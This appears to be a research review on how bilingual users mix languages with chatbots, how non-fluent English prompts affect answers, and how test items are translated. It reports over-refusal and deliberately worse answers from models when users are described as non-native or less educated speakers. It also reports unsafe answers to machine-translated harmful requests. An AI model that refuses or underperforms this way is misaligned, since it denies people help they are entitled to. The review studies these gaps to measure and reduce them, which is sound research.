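People mix languages more when the chatbot does. Bawa and colleagues had 91 people from India talk first to a chatbot that used only English, and then to one that mixed Hindi and English. Software at the time could not mix the two convincingly, so three trained linguists working behind the scenes translated each message into English for an existing chatbot and rewrote its reply with some Hindi in it. For half of the participants, the chatbot mixed languages in every reply. For the others, it began in English, added a little Hindi, and used more only if the person mixed languages too.

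Of the 91 participants, 64 (70 percent) mixed languages with the second chatbot. They were free not to, and about one in six described their Hindi as basic. On average, participants rated the mixing chatbots as more human-like than the English one, by 5.24 to 4.39 on a seven-point scale. But everyone used the English chatbot first, so novelty may explain some of the difference. The linguists' work also slowed the mixing chatbots' replies, and the researchers delayed the English chatbot's replies to match, so the conversations did not feel much like ordinary chatbot use.

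The 70 percent counts people who mixed languages at some point in a conversation of up to 15 turns, so it is not comparable to the 1.6 to 3.2 percent from Curaçao and Aruba. If each of the 64 people who mixed had done so once in 15 messages, under 5 percent of all messages would have been mixed. The shares of mixed messages in the two studies could therefore be much closer than the headline figures are.

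Geckt and colleagues tested the chatbot's influence more directly. They recruited Spanish-English bilinguals in the United States for an online game in which one player guides the other along a route on a map, with GPT-4 as the partner. When the researchers left the chatbot's language alone, 6.0 percent of participants' utterances involved a switch from one sentence to the next. The figure was 32.9 percent when the chatbot always answered in the other language, and 3.1 percent when it always answered in the participant's own. (The difference between 3.1 and 6.0 could be due to chance.)

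The last of these rules is nearly the same as the one in the Curaçao and Aruba study. The students in that study may therefore have switched languages less often than they would with most other chatbots.

About 10 percent of participants' utterances in the map game mixed languages, averaged over all versions of the chatbot. The difference from Curaçao and Aruba may be partly due to the counting rule, which classed a Spanish sentence as mixed if it contained even one English noun. The task may also have contributed, since players had to keep naming objects on the map, and many wrote phrases such as *el fork*.

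### Counting mixed messages in real logs

Nobody appears to have published a direct count of mixed-language messages in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareChat or any other large log of chatbot use. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) list code-switching among the varied ways of writing in WildChat, but they analyze how people phrase requests in about 140,000 of its sessions. They use only the first message of each session, so their analysis can't include language switches between messages.

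Figures for how many people are bilingual don't show how common mixed-language messages are. Sheth and colleagues cite an estimate that 43 percent of the world's population speaks two languages and another 13 percent speaks three. Most of the students in Curaçao and Aruba said they regularly used three or four languages, but fewer than 3 in 100 of the students' messages were mixed.

A team could produce a usable count of mixed-language messages from WildChat. For Hindi-English mixing, it should select messages by country, which the log records, because mixed messages may be labeled as English, Hindi or another language. It should take one conversation per IP address and separate pasted text from the user's own words. Then it can run a detector and ask people who speak both languages to read a random sample of the flagged messages and another of the rest.

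Measuring the rate requires samples of both flagged and unflagged messages. In the example with 10,000 messages, people who read only the 454 flagged ones would find 160 that are really mixed and miss the other 40, so they would estimate a rate of 1.6 percent instead of 2. Those 40 are spread among the 9,546 unflagged messages, and a random sample of 200 unflagged messages would probably contain one or none of them. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about four.

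## English prompts written by people whose first language is another

An English label on a logged message doesn't show whether the writer grew up speaking English. An office worker who wants two days off for a wedding might type "pls write mail to manager for 2 days leave, cousin marriage is there next week". This message would be labeled English, but it looks little like the polished English test item a researcher might write for the same request.

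A study that paired the researcher's item with a Hindi translation would not include messages like hers. Such messages may be common, since many multilingual people choose English when they use AI. Most of the students in Curaçao and Aruba said they did. The public logs don't record anyone's first language, so they can't be used to estimate how common these messages are.

### How the FABLE study worked

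The largest test of how such English affects the answers is *Lost in Translation* (September 2026), by Zhou, Lin and Jurgens. They built a dataset called FABLE from real first messages in WildChat and ShareLM, a collection of chats that users contribute. They kept five kinds of request: summaries and arguments, editing, personal writing, translation and fiction. They removed prompts that were very short, very long or in more than one language. This left 173,726 prompts, 61,871 in Chinese and the rest in English.

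The team then produced English versions of the Chinese prompts at controlled levels of fluency. They used a 1981 rubric for grading essays by learners of English, which rates content, organization, vocabulary, language use (grammar) and mechanics (spelling and punctuation) on four levels each. They gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, a Chinese prompt and a level for each dimension, and it translated the prompt to match. They planned 14 versions per prompt, ten with a random mix of levels and four with the same level on every dimension. In one example, the least fluent version begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", and the most fluent has "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

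The dataset had 190,911 versions after automatic quality checks. Fourteen versions of every Chinese prompt would have totaled about 866,000, so either the team translated only some of the prompts or the checks discarded most of the output. The second possibility would matter more, because checks for repetition and for the language of the text could remove the least fluent English first.

Finally, the researchers drew 5,000 versions at random and sent them to 34 open models, which anyone can download and run. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, graded the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers gave it a standard translation of the original Chinese prompt instead of the version the open model had answered, so its grades reflect how well each answer met the original request.

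### Which parts of fluency mattered

When a prompt scored one point higher on a fluency dimension, its answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, depending on the dimension. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher, so the difference associated with one point of fluency was between a fifth and two thirds as large.

The researchers estimated this effect for four dimensions. If the effects add up, a prompt at the top level on all four would get an answer 0.8 to 1.4 points better than a prompt at the bottom level. That would be a large difference on a five-point scale, but few real users are likely to be at the bottom on all four.

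Zhou and colleagues ran a second analysis on pairs of different Chinese prompts that had similar meanings but were translated at different levels of fluency. The table compares the two analyses.

| Dimension | Main analysis, 34 models | Similar requests, 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Larger benefit | Benefit |
| Mechanics | Larger benefit | Benefit |
| Vocabulary | Smaller benefit | Benefit |
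| Language use | Smaller benefit | Worse answers |
| Organization | Not estimated | Close to zero |

The main analysis excludes organization because its scores were too closely correlated with the other scores to separate their effects. Better grammar was associated with slightly better answers in one analysis and worse answers in the other, so the study provides little evidence that grammar matters for writing requests.

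Content had one of the larger effects, but it isn't really a measure of English. The lowest level describes ideas that are vague, off topic or insufficient, and a native speaker can easily write a request like that. The main analysis also compared different requests, not versions of the same request. If a user's original Chinese was vague, its translation would tend to score low on content and get a poor answer, however good the English was. The second analysis reduces this problem but does not remove it, since it also pairs different requests. A stronger test would send several versions of each request to the same model and compare the answers.

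Translation could also have removed details that the model needed. Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, and the ratings were not noticeably lower for prompts with low content levels. The translations lost some information, but probably not enough to explain the whole result.

The answers tended to resemble the prompts in content, organization and vocabulary, but largely did not repeat the prompts' spelling and grammar mistakes. Someone who asks for an email in simple, loosely organized English may therefore get an email written the same way. This finding and the analysis of similar requests both come from three models outside the main 34.

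The grades are uncertain. On 100 answers, the model judge's scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with the average of two people's scores. The judge also belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the prompts and 11 of the models tested. The fluency scores came from another judge, whose average scores correlated at 0.47 with the proficiency levels of real learners' essays. Model judges also make other errors that vary by language.

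### How realistic generated mistakes are

FABLE contains no English written by second-language writers. A model told to make frequent grammar mistakes may make different mistakes from a Chinese speaker, or make the same ones in different proportions. Zhou and colleagues say they did not intend to reproduce every pattern in non-native writing.

Some evidence supports using generated mistakes. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) asked a model to imitate beginner and intermediate learners, discarded the implausible results by hand, and judged that the rest covered a reasonable range of errors. But even if each mistake is plausible, the set can be unrepresentative if real learners rarely make some of them.

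In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tied the mistakes more closely to real writing. They used large collections of learners' essays to find the errors that were unusually common among speakers of each of ten languages. A model then introduced those errors into standard test questions one at a time, while a second model checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Accuracy fell by as much as 46.3 percent. However, some of the questions became hard to follow. For example, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert", which might puzzle a human reader too.

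*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method, at its beginner level, to newer models. On grade-school math problems, GPT-5.2 got 96.8 percent right in standard English, 87.4 percent with errors modeled on those of French speakers and 71.7 percent with errors modeled on those of Arabic speakers. A low rate of typing errors alone reduced accuracy to 95.5 percent.

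Grammar therefore seems to matter much more here than in FABLE. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because a missing "as" can change a math problem but rarely obscures what someone wants in an email. Some of the rewritten problems may also have lost information needed to solve them. Liu and colleagues caution that their prompts do not represent real second-language writers, so the 71.7 percent is not a measure of GPT-5.2's accuracy for Arabic speakers.

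### What a language filter removes

Before translating prompts for FABLE, Zhou and colleagues split each prompt into sentences and ran a language identification program on them. They kept a prompt only if the program assigned every sentence to the same language with confidence above 0.6. The invented messages below show how this rule would affect one Chinese speaker.

| Message | Meaning | Likely result |
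|---|---|---|
| 请帮我写一封请假邮件。 | Please help me write an email asking for leave. | Kept as Chinese |
| Please help me write a email for ask leave. | | Kept as English |
| 请帮我修改这封邮件。Dear Professor Li, I am writing for ask about the deadline. | Please help me correct this email. (The draft follows in English.) | Removed |
| 帮我写个email给manager,说我明天要work from home。 | Write an email to my manager saying I'll work from home tomorrow. | Depends on the program's confidence |

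The third message is an ordinary request from someone who needs help with English, and the filter removes it because it contains both languages. People are especially likely to paste text in another language when they ask for editing or translation, two of the five tasks in FABLE. The filter therefore probably removed prompts from many of the people the study is about. It may also have removed some prompts entirely in English, because short or misspelled sentences can lower the program's confidence.

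The team used the rule because it needed prompts in one language to translate. Such cleaning steps are common and can look harmless when few messages in a log mix languages. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many prompts the rule removed or which tasks they came from, so readers can't tell how much bilingual writing the dataset lost.

A team that needs such a filter should run it only on the user's own words and report how many prompts it removed for each task. If the filter removes half the editing requests, the results for editing apply only to people who use only one language.

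### Prompts from real second-language writers

For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2025) recruited 124 participants and gave them examples from ten existing test datasets with part of the prompt missing. The participants saw the instructions and the desired answer, and wrote the missing part in English. The researchers put the resulting 12,519 pieces of writing into prompts for five models, including GPT-4o and Claude models from 2024.

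*Native Design Bias* compared three groups: native speakers who had learned English from speakers in countries such as the United States or Britain, other native speakers, and non-native speakers. On questions with one correct answer, models were most accurate for the first group. The other two groups got similar results, which suggests that being a native speaker mattered less than which English a person had learned. The differences were small. In the 2024 preprint, GPT-4o was 95 percent accurate for the first group and 93 percent accurate for everyone else.

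Part of even this gap may come from the content of the prompts. One example asked participants to write three reasons why "We eat many people" makes no sense, only one of them correct. A native speaker's correct reason mentioned cannibalism, and the wrong ones were easy to rule out. A non-native speaker wrote "Eating people is a crime" as the correct reason and "People can't be eaten" as a wrong one. GPT-4o picked the wrong one, as many people might. The researchers regard this as a difference in phrasing, since the sentence is a direct translation from the writer's first language, but the non-native speaker's question also seems harder.

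The ranking reversed on one task, in which participants wrote food reviews to match a star rating and models guessed the rating from the review. Models were least accurate for the first group. GPT-4o's wrong guesses were too high about 70 percent of the time for that group, compared with about 50 percent for the others.

For longer answers such as stories and summaries, the three groups got results of similar quality. This seems to conflict with FABLE, but the two studies cover different levels of English. Most participants in *Native Design Bias* rated their English at one of the two highest levels of the European scale, while FABLE includes prompts written to imitate very poor English. Both results could be correct if answers get worse only when the English is weak, but this is a guess because neither study tested real beginners.

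The scoring method also affected the result. The preprint compared each answer with the one the model gave to the original prompt and found that non-native speakers did better overall on these tasks. In the published version, a model judge graded the answers directly and the advantage disappeared.

### Telling the model who is writing

Reusens and colleagues also told the models whether the writer was a native English speaker, sometimes falsely. On questions with one correct answer, the models were less accurate when told that the writer was non-native, whether or not this was true. In the preprint, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on non-native speakers' prompts was 63 percent when it was told they were non-native and 87 percent when it was told they were native. Sonnet answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, which counted as wrong. The drop shows a misplaced attempt to adapt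 to the user more than a lack of knowledge.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 percent of the questions when the biography described a less educated non-native English speaker, compared with 3.61 percent when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase, but all three models answered the misconception questions less accurately for non-native speakers.

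That experiment changed the description of the user and kept the questions the same, so it can't show how a model responds to second-language writing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their model-written biographies may be caricatures. MIT News covered the study in February 2026, after its presentation at a conference, but the models it tested date from 2024.

Newer studies repeat only parts of it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared users who stated their identity with users whose dialect only suggested it, including speakers of Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The two small open models they tested refused more often when users stated their identity. This is a reason not to substitute a biography for the way someone writes, but the researchers wrote the dialect lines themselves with a model's help and did not vary how well the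 user knew English.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs et al., 2026) tested current models on political questions with user biographies that varied in education, age, gender, race and ideology. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4 percent of the time, and no trait changed that rate by as much as 5 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent of the time, and the user's stated ideology made the largest difference. English proficiency was not among the traits, so it is still unclear whether current Claude models treat people described as non-native speakers differently.

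A direct follow-up would be to ask second-language writers to put the same questions in their own English, and then give the model each version with and without a biography. That would separate the effect of how people write from the effect of what the model is told about them.

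## What a change of language tells the listener

A filter like FABLE's discards messages that mix two languages, but a person who speaks both might infer something from the change itself. If a colleague who writes in English all day asks in Hindi how someone's mother is doing, she is probably asking as a friend.

Linguists have studied switches between languages for more than fifty years. They have good evidence that a switch can carry meaning, but no reliable way to tell what a particular switch means.

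### Situation and topic

Much of this research goes back to Jan-Petter Blom and John Gumperz's 1972 study of Hemnesberget, a Norwegian village where people used both a local dialect and a standard form of Norwegian. Blom and Gumperz distinguished two kinds of switching. In situational switching, speakers change language because the situation has changed, for example when a stranger joins the conversation. In metaphorical switching, the situation stays the same, and the speaker uses the other language for its associations.

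For example, a bank clerk in Delhi who has been speaking English might say, "Please sign here and here. *Aur beti ki padhai kaisi chal rahi hai?*" (And how are your daughter's studies going?) The clerk is still at the counter with the same customer, but the Hindi makes the exchange friendlier. This is a metaphorical switch. It would have been situational if the clerk had changed to Hindi because the next customer didn't speak English.

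The distinction is hard to apply when the topic changes too, as it does in the clerk's question. In their Caribbean study, Bush and colleagues regard the move from university life to food and culture as a change of situation, although the students were still typing to the same chatbot. By that standard, the clerk's question could also be a situational switch.

*Codeswitching in Hemnesberget* (Maehlum, 1996) criticizes the original study's sharp division between dialect and standard on both theoretical and methodological grounds. If villagers blended the two, an observer could not always tell where one ended and the other began. Words such as "report" and "school" raise the same problem in Hindi-English messages.

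### Expected and unexpected choices

Carol Myers-Scotton, who studied language use in Kenya, calls a choice of language unmarked if people expect it in a given interaction and marked if they don't. A marked choice draws attention, and speakers often make one because they want to change their relationship with the listener.

Myers-Scotton, in *Socio-psychological factors or grammatical structure?*, gives an example from a Nairobi post office. A customer asks in Swahili to withdraw money, and the clerk refuses because seven days haven't passed since the last withdrawal. The customer then says in Luo, "*Konya an marach*" (Help, I'm in trouble). The clerk answers in Luo, offering to help but warning the customer not to repeat it. Swahili is widely spoken in Nairobi, while Luo belongs to one ethnic group, so by switching to Luo the customer appeals to a bond with the clerk.

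In another of her examples, a school principal visits an international company and speaks Swahili to the guard and English to the receptionist. Both choices are expected, so the change is weak evidence of how the principal feels toward either person.

Mixing languages can be the expected choice. A Nairobi businesswoman whose phone was stolen says that a friend "*a-ka-ni-buy-i-a simu*" (bought me a phone), with the English verb "buy" inside a Swahili verb form. Myers-Scotton recorded the same habit among market women, a mechanic and young men on a minibus, and notes that some people who know less English use more of it. A listener in such a conversation probably learns nothing from one more English verb, but a sudden stretch of pure Swahili might stand out more.

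Expectations about which language to use can differ even within a household. In a Malawian family in the United States, English was the unexpected choice for the parents, and Chichewa was for the children. Someone who knew only that the family was bilingual would not know which switches to pay attention to.

In *The Social Meaning of Bilingual Talk*, Auer uses examples from Moldova, Estonia, Jamaica, Germany and Fiji to argue that the meaning of mixing languages depends on speakers' attitudes toward the languages in their society. In his view, neither Gumperz nor Myers-Scotton fully explains this meaning. Researchers therefore need fresh evidence before applying an interpretation that works in Nairobi to speakers in Mumbai.

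### Where people switch within a sentence

Grammar limits where speakers can switch languages. Poplack (1980), in *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL*, analyzed the speech of 20 Puerto Ricans in New York and proposed two rules. Under the equivalence constraint, people tend to switch at points where the word order of both languages matches. Under the free morpheme constraint, they don't switch between a word and an ending that can't stand alone, which rules out *eat-iendo* for "eating".

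One speaker said, "I told him that *pa' que la trajera ligero*" (I told him that so he would bring it fast). The switch comes where English and Spanish put the parts of the sentence in the same order. It could not come between "told" and "him" because "him" follows the verb in English while Spanish *le* goes before it, as the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences' *Five surprising truths about language mixing* explains.

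The Swahili verb with "buy" inside it seems to break the second rule. Myers-Scotton counts such verbs as code-switching. Poplack would call "buy" a borrowing here because it takes Swahili grammar, even if nobody had used it that way before. In *The second decade (1973–1983)*, she reports that most mixing consists of single words, and that nearly all of them immediately adopt the grammar of the surrounding language. She adds that in 1980 she wrongly classed many of them as switches.

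If Poplack is right, most English words in a Hindi message need no special explanation. A count that treats each one as a signal would mostly measure vocabulary.

But a speaker can still have a reason to prefer a borrowed word. In Hong Kong, a student who had agreed to go a day without English wanted to invite a male friend to play war games. She would normally have used the English term in a Cantonese sentence. Cantonese has its own term, but it also has a sexual meaning, and using it embarrassed them both. The English term would have avoided that meaning.

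Poplack also found that fluent bilinguals switched at many points within sentences, while less fluent ones mostly switched between sentences, and both groups kept to the grammar of each language. Heavy mixing within a sentence is therefore poor evidence that someone struggles with either language. This kind of mixing can also show who the speaker is talking to. In Poplack's earlier work, a balanced bilingual mostly reserved it for members of the same ethnic group.

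### How strongly a language is felt

Many bilinguals say their first language affects them more. *The emotional force of swearwords and taboo words* (Dewaele, 2004) reports that 1,039 multilinguals who filled in a web questionnaire rated such words as strongest in their first language and weaker in each language they learned later.

The order in which people learned their languages explained only part of how strong they found the swearwords. People who had learned a language at least partly outside the classroom rated its swearwords as stronger than did people who had learned it only in lessons. Ratings also rose with proficiency and frequency of use, and people who were losing their first language found its swearwords weaker. A woman in Bengaluru who learned Kannada first but has argued with friends in English since she was twelve may feel English insults quite strongly.

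Aneta Pavlenko, a linguist who studies bilingualism and emotion, reviewed physical evidence that supports the same conclusion. Emotional words produce larger changes in the skin's electrical activity, a sign of arousal, when bilinguals encounter them in their first language. She has also warned against explaining every switch by emotional strength, because people often switch when one language has no exact match for a concept in the other.

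Later results are less consistent. In *Thirty shades of offensiveness*, Dewaele (2016) compared 1,159 native English speakers with 1,165 people who had learned English as a foreign language. The learners rated most of the negative words as more offensive than the native speakers did, but not the most abusive word on the list. Someone can feel a foreign insult less and still overestimate how rude it is. *Behavioral evidence for differences in emotional resonance* (2022) calls the findings on first and second languages mixed, and suggests that differences in how people learned their second language may be one reason.

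### Switching to talk about something painful

If a language learned later feels weaker, people might choose it for subjects they want some distance from. *Embarrassment guides language choice* (Lau and Vazquez-Olivieri, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 1,083 bilinguals in five countries.

In the first, 402 native Mandarin speakers in Beijing looked at pairs of statements, one embarrassing and one neutral. The embarrassing ones covered subjects such as toilet habits, lying about qualifications and betraying a friend's secret. Told that they would later read the statements aloud to other people, participants assigned one statement in each pair to Mandarin and the other to English. They chose English for the embarrassing statement in 78 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. The figure was 85 percent for disgusting subjects and 72 percent for private ones.

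To check whether people simply found English more suitable for frank talk, the researchers tested native English speakers who had learned Spanish and native Spanish speakers who had learned English. Each group preferred its foreign language for embarrassing subjects, which is good evidence that the associations of English don't explain the whole effect.

Participants in Beijing had to use each language once per pair, so they chose only which statement to say in English. The 78 percent therefore does not show how often people would switch in conversation. The participants had started learning English at an average age of 9.7, and the study excluded anyone who had grown up speaking the foreign language at home. Given Dewaele's findings on learning and use, the preference may be weaker among people who use both languages every day.

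Therapists have reported for decades that some patients switch to their second language to talk about trauma. Lau and Vazquez-Olivieri consider these reports weak evidence, because a therapist notices when a patient switches languages during a painful story but is unlikely to notice when a patient continues in the same one. They describe their own study as the first experimental evidence that expected emotion guides the choice of language. However, Bond and Lai had already found in a 1986 experiment that bilinguals in Hong Kong spoke more English, their second language, when asked about embarrassing topics.

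Real conversations are harder to interpret. For *Codeswitching and emotional alignment*, Ladegaard (2018) recorded women in Java who had returned from domestic work abroad, many after severe abuse. One, whom he calls Sari, had been jailed in the United Arab Emirates after her employer falsely accused her of stealing a necklace. She told her story in Indonesian for about five minutes, began to cry, and then said in English, "the trauma is so deep."

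Sari's switch fits the idea that English gave her some distance, but she went on sobbing in English and said the pain was the same. Her interpreter had just spoken English, but probably too quietly to prompt the switch, and Sari hadn't switched when the interpreter spoke English earlier. The researcher sitting with her also spoke English, so she may have wanted to tell him directly. Ladegaard concludes that the women switched to address particular listeners and to align with them emotionally. Even with a recording and years of fieldwork, he couldn't rule out every other explanation for Sari's switch.

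### Moral choices in a foreign language

A foreign language can also affect what people decide. In 2014 Albert Costa and colleagues gave bilinguals the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a bridge into its path. In their first experiment, about a fifth of those who read it in their native language said they would push him, compared with about a third of those who read it in a foreign language. Language made little difference in a version where people could save the five by pulling a switch, a choice that usually provokes a weaker emotional reaction.

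One explanation is that a foreign language may make people think harder about the outcome. Another is that it may weaken their horror at killing someone. Hayakawa and colleagues (2017) separated the two by adding dilemmas in which following the moral rule also led to the best outcome. In a foreign language, people cared less about the rule but no more about the outcome, which supports the second explanation.

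The effect does not appear in everyone. Čavar and Tytus (2018) found none among Croatian speakers with very good German. But meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have found a shift on average, including those by Circi and colleagues (2021) and Stankovic and colleagues (2022).

These experiments give each person a whole dilemma in a language the researchers choose. They provide some reason to think that a person asking for advice in a foreign language may weigh the problem differently, but not that a single English sentence in a Hindi message has the same effect. (Whether a model's moral answers also vary by language is a separate question, and a difference there could have a different cause.)

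### One message read closely

Suppose a woman in Lucknow who lives with her parents sends this invented message to a chatbot:

*Papa ne kal sabke saamne bola job chhod do. Bhaiya bhi bole "don't create a scene". Mummy kehti hain thoda adjust kar lo. Main chup rahi but honestly I feel like a failure. Should I move out? Log kya kahenge..*

Her father has told her in front of everyone to quit her job, her brother has told her not to make a scene, and her mother wants her to put up with it. The table gives one possible signal and a simpler explanation for each change of language.

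| Words | Possible signal | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *job* | None | It is an everyday word in Hindi |
| "don't create a scene" | Quotation, perhaps to make the brother sound cold | He said it in English |
| *adjust kar lo* | Quotation, since the word is her mother's | Many Hindi speakers use "adjust" for putting up with something |
| "but honestly I feel like a failure" | Shame, and some distance from it | She usually reads and writes about feelings in English |
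| "Should I move out?" | A turn from telling the story to asking for help | She expects chatbots to work best in English |
| *Log kya kahenge* | Closeness to her family and its worries | It is a set phrase with no English equivalent |

The simpler explanations could all be right. If she writes every message this way, mixing is her unmarked choice, and the switches may not reflect her feelings. The sentence about failure deserves more attention if she normally writes to the chatbot in Hindi. Her earlier messages would be better evidence than any general rule about what using English means.

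More than one explanation can apply to the same words. She may type "failure" because it is the word that comes to mind and also because it is easier than saying something similar in Hindi.

A plain English translation would be:

*Yesterday my father told me in front of everyone to quit my job. My brother also said, "Don't create a scene." My mother says I should adjust a little. I kept quiet, but honestly I feel like a failure. Should I move out? What will people say?*

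And in plain Hindi:

*कल पिताजी ने सबके सामने कहा कि नौकरी छोड़ दो। भैया ने भी कहा, "तमाशा मत करो।" माँ कहती हैं कि थोड़ा समझौता कर लो। मैं चुप रही, लेकिन सच कहूँ तो मुझे लगता है कि मैं नाकाम हूँ। क्या मुझे घर छोड़ देना चाहिए? लोग क्या कहेंगे?*

Both versions tell the same story, but each loses part of the original.

| Detail in the original | Plain English | Plain Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| The writer is a woman (*rahi* is a feminine verb form) | Lost | Kept |
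| The brother is older than she is (*bhaiya*) | Lost | Kept |
| "Adjust", meaning to put up with it | Sounds more like getting used to something | Becomes "compromise", as if both sides would give way |
| "Move out" | Kept | Becomes "leave home", which can suggest a break with the family |
| *Log kya kahenge*, a familiar phrase about family reputation | Reads as an ordinary question | Kept |
| Which thoughts are in which language | Lost | Lost |
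| Casual spelling in Latin letters | Lost | Lost |

The first two losses don't depend on any theory of switching. A reader of the English version can't tell whether the writer is a son or a daughter, or whether the brother has the authority of an older sibling. Many people would want to know both before advising someone in this position to leave. A translator would have to notice that these details were missing before restoring them with "as their daughter" and "my older brother".

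The meaning of the language changes themselves is much less certain. Other Hindi-English speakers might disagree about the sentence on failure, and someone from a family that speaks English at home might find no significance in its choice of language. A researcher who wants to label such signals should ask several people from the writer's community and report where they disagree.

### Whether any of this applies to chatbots

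People may have less reason to use a change of language as a signal when they are talking to a machine. The customer in the Nairobi post office switched to Luo because the clerk could recognize a shared background and bend a rule. A chatbot has no ethnic group, and a user may not expect it to notice the switch.

Embarrassment could also work differently when someone is typing to a machine. Lau and Vazquez-Olivieri's participants expected to read to an audience, and they preferred the foreign language partly because they expected milder social consequences. Someone typing alone may not need that protection. But part of the discomfort may come from seeing the words in one's first language, and that part would remain without an audience.

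Bush and colleagues set out two opposite predictions. If people have no settled expectation about which language to use with a chatbot, their choice should follow the topic and the chatbot's own language. If they have carried over the habit of using English with computers, English should dominate whatever the topic. The results partly support both predictions, since English dominated but its use fell somewhat when the topic changed.

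The students also rated how comfortable they were switching languages with a chatbot compared with a person. The average rating was 2.93 on a five-point scale, close to the neutral midpoint of 3. A second question reversed the comparison and should have produced opposite answers, but the two sets of answers were almost unrelated. The survey therefore gives little information about comfort in either direction. Neither conversation dealt with a painful subject, so the study also can't show whether people change language to discuss one.

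If English is the expected language for chatbots, the usual interpretation of a language switch might need to change. A user who switches to English to describe a family quarrel may just be returning to the default. A switch out of English could be more informative, although a user might also switch because they can't think of an English phrase.

*Do LLMs model human linguistic variation?* (Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce bilinguals' word choices. It studied cases where a Hindi speaker can use either a Hindi verb or an English verb with *karna* ("to do"), as the mother does with "adjust". Both are grammatical, but speakers often prefer one. The researchers compared native speakers' judgments with how predictable each version was to models of several families and sizes. The models did not reliably match the speakers, though some came closer after specific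 training.

That is a reason to doubt that a model will pick up on a subtle choice of words, but it doesn't test how models respond to one. How well a model predicts verbs may not show whether it will notice what a switch suggests about the user or give suitable advice.

The chatbot experiments by Bawa, Geckt, Bush and their colleagues don't settle this either, because none of them tested whether the chatbot's advice took a switch into account. A direct test would give a model two versions of the Lucknow message that differ only in the language of one sentence, for example "I feel like a failure" and *mujhe lagta hai main fail ho gayi hoon*. Each version would need many runs, because a model's answers vary even for the same prompt. Bilingual readers who didn't know which version had produced which answer could then judge whether the advice differed, and whether the switch was a good reason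 for it to differ.

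## Translating test items and checking the translation

Translating the Lucknow message into plain English hid the writer's sex and her brother's age. Researchers more often translate test items from English into other languages, and this also changes details. A study that uses translated items to compare languages therefore needs a reader of each language to check them.

### The case for translating

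When a study pairs each English item with its translation, a tricky request is tricky in both languages. Differences in difficulty mostly cancel out, so the study needs fewer items.

Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of harmful requests in English and 75 percent in language B. If each language has its own set of *n* requests, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of the 5-point gap is √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / *n*). If both languages share the same *n* requests, the error depends only on the requests with different outcomes in the two languages. If the model refuses 8 percent only in English and 3 percent only in language B, the standard error is √((0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05²) / *n*). To bring it down to 2 points, the study needs about 870 requests per language with separate sets, but about 270 with a shared set.

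Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* to test 25 decision models, which choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. They matched 1,880 English items with 23,746 versions in 13 other languages. Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Even the smallest average loss, 1.6 points in Malay, was too large to be due to chance.

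Some measures require the same items in every language. For *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), researchers wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion and health in South Asia, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages. On average, a model's answers to all 12 versions of a prompt received the same safety label 12.8 percent of the time. This is a demanding standard, because even if each version independently had a 90 percent chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it only 28 percent of the time (0.9^12). The study also shows that translated items don't have to be about American life.

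Machine translation also takes little time or computing power. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) machine-translated 100 requests from a standard English safety test into five languages, sent all the versions to a small open model and had another model label the answers. This took about two hours on one laptop. Most languages also have few alternatives. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) report in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* that broad test sets that don't depend on machine translation exist for fewer than 30 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

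Gaikwad's results also show why translations need checking. Excluding requests about copyright, the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in the other languages. Gaikwad acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show how much of this difference came from the translations. One of the highest rates of unsafe answers, for a group of requests in Yoruba, is based on six answers that no Yoruba speaker had read.

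### How people translate tests for people

Developers of school exams and psychological tests have faced this problem for decades. The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines. Only five cover developing the new version, including the translation itself. Four cover confirming that the new version works as intended, which requires data from people who have taken the test. The rest cover what to settle beforehand, how to give and score the test, and what to document.

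Survey researchers often follow a similar procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). The table applies it to an invented item: "A coworker asks you to cover for her on Friday. What do you say?"

| Step | What a team does for German | With machine translation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Two translators work separately. One writes *vertreten* (do her work for her), the other *decken* (hide her absence). | The program picks one meaning. |
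| Review | The translators and a reviewer reconcile the two versions and notice that the English allows both. | Nobody learns that there was a choice. |
| Adjudication | The researcher decides which meaning the study needs, and may reword the English. | The program's choice stands. |
| Pretesting | A few German speakers explain the item in their own words. | The model being tested is the first to read it. |
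| Documentation | The team records the decision and the reason. | At best, the team records which program it used. |

Having two independent translators matters most in this example because one working alone might have chosen *decken* without noticing the other meaning. The German item would then have tested whether the model condones a lie, while the English item perhaps tested whether it recommends doing a favor.

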